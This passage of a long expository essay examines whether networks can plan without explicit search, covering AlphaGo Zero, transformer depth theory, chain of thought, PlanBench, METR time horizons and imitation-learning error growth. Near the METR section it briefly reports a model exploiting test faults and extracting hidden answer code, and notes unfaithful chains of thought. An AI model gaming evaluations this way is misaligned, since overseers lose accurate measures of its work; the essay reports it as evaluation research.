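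The number of layers doesn't explain the whole decline. Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network further by having it play against itself without search, and its success at mate in four rose to about 81% with no added layers. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the right move had been its second choice. The extra training mostly fixed these near misses, and it fixed no puzzle where the original network gave the solution a probability below about 5%.

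A version of the network trained only on puzzles solved more of a large puzzle set than the original did (96.8% compared with 93.9%), but it was a worse player, losing 730 of 1,000 games against the original.

### What search still adds

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor of AlphaGo, gives the most striking comparison between a network alone and the same network with search. DeepMind (2017) describes how the system learned Go entirely by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Each cycle of training, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out in detail, has three steps:

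1. In each position, the network gives a probability p for every move and a value v for the position. A tree search with 1,600 trials uses these to produce better move probabilities, π.
2. The program plays the game to the end with moves drawn from π and records the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π ln p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

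If the network gives a good move a probability of 0.2 and the search raises it to 0.6, training pushes the network's probability towards 0.6. The next search starts from the improved network and can look further along promising lines of play. Over many cycles, the network learns to find moves in one pass that earlier versions needed a search to find.

The network alone never became as strong as the network with search. The comparison below also includes two chess programs that Ruoss and colleagues tested with 400 trials per move. The Go and chess ratings use different scales.

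| Program | Network alone | Network evaluates every legal move | Network with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | Not given | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, older network (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 Elo points means that AlphaGo Zero's network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The chess gaps of 693 and 566 points are much smaller, but the programs with search would still be expected to score more than 95%. Comparing the positions one move ahead recovers between a fifth and a third of the difference.

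Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network nevertheless came within 90 Elo points of the program that beat the European Go champion in 2015, which did use search. One pass through a later network can therefore be nearly as good as an earlier network with search. The later network still plays better when search is added.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

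### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to replace search. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board's size. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then had saved versions of them play using search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

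On the largest board, ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much computation during play. A program that needs a tree of 225 positions could therefore do without search after about 100 times as much training, because each tenfold increase would make the tree about 15 times smaller. The exchange ends when the tree has only one position, because the network is then playing without search.

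Jones had expected search to need less compute than training, and he suggests why it may not. A search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve the network on every position it might be given. But if a program plays enough games, the compute used for training is spread over all of them. For a decision that somebody faces only once, search is likely to need less compute.

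Each time the board grew by one row and one column, the computation needed to learn perfect play increased sevenfold. If that continued, an 11 × 11 board would take 49 times as much computation as a 9 × 9 board.

In a rough modern counterpart from chess, Monroe's Leela network was rated 2466 without a tree search when it evaluated every legal move, and AlphaZero was rated 2470 with 400 trials. The ratings come from separate tournaments, though both scales are set relative to Ruoss's largest network. Monroe's newer network also has a better design, so the similar ratings don't show what more training alone would have achieved.

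### The limit on a fixed number of layers

A transformer with 16 layers performs only 16 serial steps, because each layer processes all parts of the input at once. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) points out that this parallelism makes transformers practical to train at enormous scale but also restricts what they can compute.

Theorists often study this restriction with directed-graph reachability. A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows, and reachability means that a chain of arrows leads from one given node to another. For example, a robot can get from A to D in a maze if D is reachable from A in the graph whose nodes are the squares and whose arrows are the possible moves.

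*The Parallelism Tradeoff* proves that a transformer with fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that simple circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, where each element may count how many of its inputs are on and the number of elements grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The conclusion that such a transformer cannot solve every reachability problem depends on several assumptions:

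- The number of layers stays the same while the graphs grow without limit.
- The numbers inside the network have limited precision. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* lets the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the input's length, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real computer uses.
- Reachability lies outside TC⁰. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.
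- The network answers in one pass and has to be right about every graph.

The conclusion holds only if all of these conditions do. In particular, it doesn't rule out a network that solves every graph up to a certain size, or nearly all the graphs that people care about.

Planning becomes much harder when the problem gives a compact description of the rules instead of a list of all the states. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for problems in STRIPS, a standard language that describes each state by a set of true-or-false facts. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A few facts can describe a huge number of states, and the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs one disk at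 a time, 20 disks have about 3.5 billion arrangements and the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete when the levels can be any size. No known method solves every such problem in a practical amount of time, so the result limits hand-written planners too. Guez and colleagues' network still solved nearly all the standard levels.

### Depth that grows slowly

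Value iteration needs 1,000 rounds for a route of 1,000 steps. Checking only whether one node can reach another takes far fewer rounds if every node keeps a list of the nodes it can reach. At the start, each list contains the nodes one step away. In the first round, each node adds the lists of all the nodes on its own list, which then covers every node within two steps. The range doubles with each round, to four steps, then eight, and reaches 1,024 after ten rounds.

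*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that transformers can decide whether a graph is connected if their depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. Networks that pass messages only between neighbouring nodes need many more layers, because each layer moves information only one node further.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a single set of weights is enough for graphs of every size if the network repeats a block of its middle layers more often for larger inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that, with their method, a transformer fixed at 32 layers can handle any graph of up to 128 nodes, and one fixed at 80 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 70B, can handle up to 2.1 billion. These figures imply that every two additional layers double the size of the largest graph the network can handle. Making the network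 wider instead is very inefficient, because under standard assumptions the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

The proof shows what a network with suitable weights could do, but training may not find those weights. The method also needs the whole graph as input. It can't shorten planning for the Tower of Hanoi in the same way, because the input describes the rules rather than the graph, and the network would have to keep track of 3.5 billion arrangements by itself.

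### The first step of a star

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, found a planning problem that a person can solve at a glance but that language models fail to learn in ordinary training. The problem uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from a central node. The network is given all the arrows in random order, the centre, and a target at the end of one arm, and has to write out the route from the centre to the target.

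Suppose the centre is node 7, and the two arms are 7→3→12→5 and 7→9→1→8. If the target is 8, only the first step, from 7 to 9, requires planning. A solver can find it by working backwards, since only 1 leads to 8 and only 9 leads to 1. After that, the solver just follows the single arrow out of each node until it reaches 8.

During ordinary training, the network is given all the correct earlier numbers of the route when it predicts the next one. If the route so far is 7, 9, it can predict the 1 by looking up the arrow that starts at 9. It quickly learns this rule, which predicts everything except the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the rule a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. They confirmed that trained networks use the rule by giving them a wrong first step, after which the networks followed the wrong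 arm.

Once the network has learned the shortcut, only the first step can still train it to plan. To get that step right, it has to trace the entire arm backwards, and training doesn't reward it for tracing only part of the arm, so it ends up guessing. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same failure on stars of various sizes, with accuracy no better than chance. On a star with five arms of four steps each, a network that guesses the first step predicts 80% of individual steps correctly when given the correct earlier steps, but finds the full route only 20% of the time.

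As a remedy, Bachmann and Nagarajan hide the correct earlier steps during training, so the network has to produce the whole route from the question alone. The arrow-following rule then no longer works, and some networks learn to solve the task. The last number is now the easiest to predict because it is the target itself, and the node that leads to it is the next easiest. This probably lets the network learn the arm from its far end. But *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy doesn't work consistently. Another change would be to have the network write the route from the target back to the centre, which would make each step easier to find because every node on an arm has only one arrow leading into it.

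A few layers are more than enough for a short arm, so this is a failure of training, and the theorems about depth don't explain it. The same failure could occur when a network predicts people from what they write. Someone may think for an hour before choosing an approach and then carry it out in routine steps. A network that learns from the written record could predict the routine steps almost perfectly and still have to guess the approach.

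### Learning to search larger graphs

With suitable training data, transformers do learn to search graphs in one pass. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a practically unlimited supply of generated graphs, then worked out from the networks' internal activity how they found their answers. For each node, a network kept a set of the nodes reachable from it. Each layer enlarged these sets by combining them, which is essentially the doubling method described above, so the number of nodes a network could search grew exponentially with its number of layers.

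The networks had more trouble learning as the graphs grew. Neither adding weights nor letting the networks write out their search solved the problem. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) gives one possible reason. A transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers. It learns the general method only if its training graphs stay within that range, so harder examples can make it learn less.

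The shape of the graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) finds that transformers learn connectivity well on grids with few dimensions and badly on graphs made of many separate chains. Making the network larger helped more on the grids than on the chains. A maze is a two-dimensional grid, so a network that plans well in mazes may do worse on problems that branch into many unrelated lines.

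### Whether people's plans reach these limits

The theorems describe the worst case, but a network that predicts people only has to find the plans that people find. Dziwniel and Lu's players spent an average of 4.5 seconds on a move when they had plenty of time. At the slower speed that Kuperwajs and colleagues report, that is enough to imagine five or six positions in a row. Judging by the checkmate puzzles, one pass through a network can handle a chain of that length. This helps explain why Maia-3 predicted players better without a search than Allie did with one.

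Too few layers don't seem to be the main obstacle in these games. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks with different depths but the same number of weights. Those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles, while one with two layers solved 54.7%. The 32-layer network had narrower layers to keep its size the same, so more depth might still help larger networks. The results suggest that a moderate number of serial steps is mostly enough for typical chess decisions.

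That conclusion can't be extended to plans that take much longer. At the same speed, an hour of planning goes through 4,500 states in a row. A network might shorten that sequence by learning shortcuts or by working on many parts of the problem at once, as it does in graph search. But nobody has shown that two weeks of a mathematician's thoughts can be compressed this way. If each thought really depends on the result of the one before, a system needs more than one pass to reproduce them. A network that writes out intermediate steps gets another pass with each step it writes.

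## Learning to plan by writing out intermediate steps

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The program adds each token to the input and runs the network again. A model that writes a chain of thought before its answer can therefore save the result of one run as text and build on it in the next. If a network with 16 layers writes 1,000 tokens, its computation can pass through up to 16,000 layers in sequence. ECMWF's weather model AIFS similarly produces a ten-day forecast by making forty six-hour forecasts, each starting from the one before.

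The written text is essential because a token is the only path from the network's last layer back to its first. A later pass can also read the network's earlier internal activity, but each layer can read only what the layer below it computed. A token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the number of layers limits how many serial steps a transformer can take without a chain of thought, and writing T tokens raises that limit to T.

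### A written search for a route

Suppose a town has five one-way streets, A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F, and a driver wants to get from A to F. A network could list every place it has reached, with a note of where each one came from:

| Line | What the network looks up | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Streets out of A | B from A, C from A |
| 2 | Streets out of B | D from B |
| 3 | Streets out of C | E from C |
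| 4 | Streets out of D | Dead end |
| 5 | Streets out of E | F from E, which is the goal |
| 6 | The notes for F, E and C | Route: A, C, E, F |

Each look-up follows at most one street and reads at most one note. The network could handle a map this small in a single pass, without writing anything. But the written method also works for a map with 1,000 places, because the network only has to write more lines.

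### How many steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of intermediate tokens it may write. In this table, n is the length of the input:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and still not every reachability problem |
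| Proportional to n | Track a system with a fixed number of states, such as the order of five cups through a long series of swaps |
| Proportional to n² | Decide whether one node in a directed graph can be reached from another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The limits in the first two rows depend on the same kind of unproven assumptions as the limits on a single pass.

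The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To determine the symbol on the current square of the tape, the network has to find the machine's last visit to that square. The machine's position is the sum of its moves, but attention computes averages more easily than sums. If the machine is three squares from its starting point, its average move is 0.3 squares after ten steps but 0.15 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal show that layer normalisation, a standard rescaling operation inside transformers, can convert both averages into the same pattern, which lets the network match the current square to the earlier visit.

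Like their later result on depth, this one is about what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which training may not find. The number of tokens may also be impractical, since n² is a million for an input of 1,000 tokens. P probably doesn't include the hardest planning problems, such as Sokoban levels of unlimited size. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can in principle carry out any computation if there is no limit on the chain's length, but the solution to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi would still take more than a million moves to write down.

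Soares's objection about serial thought therefore doesn't rule out planning by a network that writes out intermediate steps, though the network still has to learn which steps to write.

### Copying the record of a search

One way to teach it is to provide written searches as examples. In *Beyond A* (2024), Lucas Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained transformers to imitate A\*, a search procedure from the 1960s. A\* gives each partly explored route the score

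f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. It always extends the route with the lowest score. A route that has taken four steps and has an estimated three to go scores 7, so A\* extends it before a route that has taken two steps and has six to go. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A\* finds a shortest route.

Each training example recorded when A\* added a state to its search tree and when it removed one, followed by the final plan. A network trained to write the whole record did much better than networks trained to write only the best plan, even though it was five to ten times smaller and had a tenth of the training data. Lehnert and colleagues then trained it further on searches it had generated itself that were shorter but still led to a best plan. The resulting network, Searchformer, found a shortest solution to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles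 and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it had learned from.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on searches that include mistakes. The searches were for solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 4, 6 and 9 and a target of 30, a search might begin with 9 − 3 = 6, which leaves 4, 6 and 6. It might then try 6 × 6 = 36, but 36 and 4 can't make 30. The search then goes back to 4, 6 and 6, tries 4 × 6 = 24, and adds the other 6 to reach 30. A record of only the best path would leave out the failed attempt and the backtracking.

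Hand-written search programs generated 500,000 such records, of which only 57% ended in a correct solution, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that an exhaustive search can produce a record too long for a transformer to read, so Gandhi and colleagues used programs that search less and sometimes miss the solution. Training on these imperfect searches still raised accuracy by 25% compared with training on the best paths alone.

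Neither Searchformer nor Stream of Search has a planning module, since no hand-written search runs when the network solves a new puzzle. But the designers needed hand-written searches to create the training examples, and they also chose the notation for states and operations. These searches play the same role as the ERA5 reconstruction does for learned weather models. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn a planning procedure that people already understand. They can't test Dewey's claim that this understanding isn't necessary.

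### Rewarding correct answers

Current reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning on outcomes, in which the designers check only the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version of the method with its R1 model in January 2025. For each question, the model writes a group of complete attempts, and a checking program gives each one a reward r, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets the score

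A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct attempt scores 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones.

If a model succeeds more often when it tests ideas and goes back after mistakes, reinforcement learning strengthens these habits, even if nobody marks the individual steps or tells the model to search. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which was trained this way without worked examples of reasoning, wrote longer chains of thought as training progressed and began to re-examine its earlier steps.

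The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. When all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Its initial ability comes from training on text, much of it written by people explaining how they solved a problem. The designers also supply the questions and the checking program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

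None of this is a planning module. The checking program can check an answer without containing any method for finding one. R1 is therefore much better evidence for Dewey than Searchformer is, although R1's designers relied on a huge record of human reasoning. OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, is less clear evidence. OpenAI did not publish its design, and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) describes its architecture as unknown, so outsiders can't rule out that it used some hand-written search.

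### PlanBench from GPT-3 to o1

*PlanBench* (2022), by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, introduced a set of planning tests for language models. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block A is on B, C is on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The hand has to lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B and place it on C. A plan is correct only if each action is possible at its point in the sequence and the last one achieves the goal.

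The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and none needs more than 16 actions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT solved none of the problems with five blocks and produced no correct plan longer than eight actions. GPT-4 did better but still failed most of the tests.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same research group, reports much better results for o1, whose preview version solved 97.8% of the 600 problems. The group also tested it on Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version that keeps the rules but replaces names such as "block" and "stack" with unrelated words. The preview solved 52.8% of these problems, whereas earlier models had solved only a few percent. When random strings replaced the names, it solved 37.3%, and earlier models solved none.

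A tree search performs equally well whatever names a problem uses, because it treats them only as labels. The preview's lower scores on the disguised problems show that it relied partly on what the words mean, or on its familiarity with Blocksworld. Its accuracy also fell quickly on 110 harder problems with ordinary names. But it still did better than its predecessors on the disguised problems, which a model that had only memorised Blocksworld solutions presumably would not have done.

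### Reasoning models against classical planners

A score of 97.8% on the original problems left little room to measure further progress. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and later extended the comparison to models released in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 actions.

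Each model received a formal description of the rules and the task, two worked examples from other domains, and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt and no tools. The hand-written planners had 30 minutes per task. One of them was LAMA, a planner from 2010 that researchers often use as a baseline, and another was Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names:

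| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

With ordinary names, GPT-5 matched LAMA and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both hand-written planners. With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems and Gemini only 6% fewer, so Gemini, the newer model, depended much less on familiar words.

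Recognising a domain gave Gemini no obvious advantage on the disguised tasks. Its chains of thought show that it recognised four of the eight domains from the rules alone, for example identifying a disguised puzzle about pushing objects on a grid as Sokoban. When the names became random, its total fell from 104 to 97 across those four domains and from 141 to 134 across the four it never recognised.

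The totals don't show how much the models searched. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, a procedure that produces valid plans of almost any length without comparing alternatives. The models were also strong in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat similar actions many times. In Sokoban, where fixed procedures are less useful, Gemini solved 15 of 45 tasks with ordinary names and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Corrêa and colleagues found that the chains of thought mixed domain-specific procedures with general problem-solving.

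A chain of thought is easier to read than a network's internal activity, but it isn't always a reliable account of how the network chose its action. In the video games that Botos and colleagues studied, some reasoning models described a shorter route and then repeated the longer one. As with a probe, researchers can learn more by changing the written plan and checking whether the action changes too.

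The models also needed far more computing resources to produce their plans. A hand-written planner typically solved a task within seconds on one processor core, while R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory just to run. Hand-written planners also still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest possible plan.

### The dispute over external verifiers

Kambhampati argued in a 2024 position paper that language models can't plan on their own but can help other programs plan. He proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan and an external verifier checks it. If the verifier finds an error, it reports it and the model tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass the check.

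Checking plans with a verifier can make an unreliable model useful. Suppose a model finds a valid plan on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts is valid is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the verifier can identify a valid one. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain may be smaller.

A plan verifier works through the actions in order, checks that each one is possible and calculates the state that follows, using a hand-written transition model. A tree search needs such a model too, but it also has to propose and compare plans, which the verifier doesn't do. A network that needs a verifier like this has learned to generate plans but still relies on people to specify exactly what each action does.

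The results of Corrêa and colleagues contradict the stronger part of Kambhampati's position, that language models can't plan by themselves. The models they tested got no feedback, and the verifier only checked the finished plans. But even Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names, and a user without a verifier could not be sure which of its plans would work. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that the models can't guarantee a valid plan and suggest combining them with classical planners. There is still a practical reason to use a verifier where a faulty plan would have serious consequences.

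Reinforcement learning on outcomes also narrows the disagreement, because the checking program does some of the work during training that Kambhampati wanted a verifier to do during use. The trained model can then plan without the program, but its plans are not guaranteed to be correct.

A verifier is less helpful for predicting people. People make plans that don't work, and a system that rejects every invalid plan would never predict one. The hand-written planner for 4-in-a-row had to make errors to imitate human players, and a verifier would remove such errors.

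### Tasks that take people hours

PlanBench measures difficulty by the number of blocks and actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it by how long a task takes a skilled person, which makes its results easier to compare with Taylor's claims about an hour or two weeks of thought. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The models work as agents and can run commands and read the results before deciding what to do next.

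METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time t. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. With h = 12 hours and β = 1, the model would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

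Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for the first five models below, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the sixth:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
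| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | At least 16 hours |

The last two values are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. The best models solved so many of the hardest tasks that few were left to show where they fail. METR (2026) also reports that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the updated task set had measured human times, while the rest relied on estimates.

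*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that handling the human completion times differently changed the estimated rate of progress by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

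Any method that rewards or measures only outcomes is also vulnerable to cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

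Results are weaker on work that is hard to check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But the newest models had improved over the year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Measurements from inside an AI company also give shorter times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's charts badly overstate what AI systems can do in practice. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because METR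 chose self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, while real work often depends on knowledge nobody has written down.

### Doing the work and predicting the worker

Taylor doubted that primitive planning would be enough to predict someone who does novel research for more than an hour, partly because the predictor has to choose well which thoughts to pursue. METR's results show that trained networks can now choose well enough to finish many tasks of that length without a hand-written tree search. OpenAI's figures suggest that they can also do some real research this way, though less reliably.

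Chain length is no longer an obvious obstacle either. If a model needed ten tokens for each of the roughly 4,500 states a person could imagine in an hour, it would write 45,000 tokens, within the limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached in the planning tests. Two working weeks of imagining states at the same rate would take about 3.6 million tokens, so a model would have to save its results and continue from them, or find a shorter way to the answer.

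But METR measures whether a model can do a task, while Taylor's claim was about predicting what a person will do. Suppose there are five ways to repair a program and programmers choose each equally often. An agent that always finds a working repair scores 100% on METR's measure, but it will match a particular programmer's choice only 20% of the time. It is also likely to take different steps to reach a repair. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people and can often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly.

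The difference matters less when a question has a single correct answer and the person is sure to find it. A system that solves the problem then also predicts the person's answer, as in Taylor's example of the mathematician, although it may not predict any of the person's steps or how long they take.

Training on outcomes may make a model worse at predicting people, since it rewards success whether or not a person would have succeeded the same way. For example, AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves than a network trained on human games.

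The prediction tests in chess and 4-in-a-row show what a direct test would require, but they cover single moves that people usually make within seconds. The comparison by Botos and colleagues covers whole video games, but its main measure doesn't test whether a model can predict a particular player's actions.

To test Taylor's claim, researchers could record many programmers working on the same task for a day, then stop each record partway through. A model would predict what the programmer tries next and when they give up on an approach. Researchers could compare its predictions with those of a system that works out the best way to continue. If the two did equally well, planning toward the programmer's goal would be enough to predict the programmer, as Soares expected. If the model did better, it would have learned something about how people work that planning toward their goals leaves out.

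## Accumulated errors, changed circumstances and mistaken goals

In a test like this, a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next one, because each prediction starts from a situation that a real programmer reached. If the model replaced the programmer, it would act on each prediction and make the next one from the resulting situation, so a mistake would affect everything that followed. The model might also meet circumstances that no recorded programmer had met, or work towards a goal that the programmers didn't have.

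### How small errors accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose an expert drives for T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road. In the situations that the expert gets into, the clone picks a different action with an average probability of ε per step. An informal version of the argument goes like this:

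1. Until the clone makes a mistake, it is in the same situations as the expert, so ε describes it correctly.
2. The error probabilities of the T steps add up to Tε, so the chance of making any mistake is at most Tε.
3. After a mistake, the clone may be somewhere that its data don't cover, such as on the gravel beside the road. In the worst case, it then pays 1 on every remaining step, or up to T in total.
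4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of a mistake during the run is at most 0.1 and the damage is at most 100, so the expected extra cost is at most 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be Tε = 0.1. The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the clone's mistakes come at the very start. If they are equally likely at every step, the same argument gives about 5.

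*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a case where errors accumulate. A network predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and in use it works from its own previous output. If the sequence alternates between left and right, one slip reverses every later output until the network slips again. If the chance of a slip at each step is ε = 0.001, the paper's formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong outputs in 100 steps.

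Their remedy, DAgger, lets the clone act and then asks the expert what to do in each situation the clone has reached. It adds the answers to the training data, retrains the clone and repeats the cycle. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost falls to uTε, with ε now measured in the situations the clone reaches. In the example, that is 0.3 for u = 3. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert. A program can answer any number of such questions, but a person would have to say what she would do in thousands of situations she would never have got into.

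Accumulated errors are easier to address in weather models. ECMWF trains its AIFS model on chains of the model's own predictions, and it can check every later step against the recorded weather because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. But a record of a person's choices doesn't show what the person would have done after the network's mistake.

### When the growth disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argued in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the growth with T² is often avoidable. The older argument bounds the chance of a mistake anywhere in a run by multiplying the average error per step by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues bounded that chance directly. If the clone departs from the expert in 5% of runs, and the total reward for a run is at most 1, the clone's average reward is at most 0.05 below the expert's, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

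They proved that the loss is at most

8R ln(2N/p) / M

where R is the most that a run can earn, N is the number of policies that training chooses among, M is the number of recorded runs, and p is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies and p = 0.05, about 14,000 recorded runs keep the loss below 1% of R. If the expert can earn 1 on every step, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, but still not to T².

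The guarantee has several conditions:

- Training minimises the log-loss, as it usually does in behavioural cloning.
- The candidate policies include the expert's own.
- The policy uses the same weights at every step, as a language model does. With separate weights for each step, the growth with T² can return.
- The expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary and every step carries a reward, the number of runs needed can again grow with T².

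Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the clones did no worse over longer runs.

People fit these conditions poorly. They vary their choices and rely on information that the network never receives, so there may be no candidate policy that exactly matches theirs. The guarantee therefore applies much better to a network that imitates a chess program than to one that imitates a human player.

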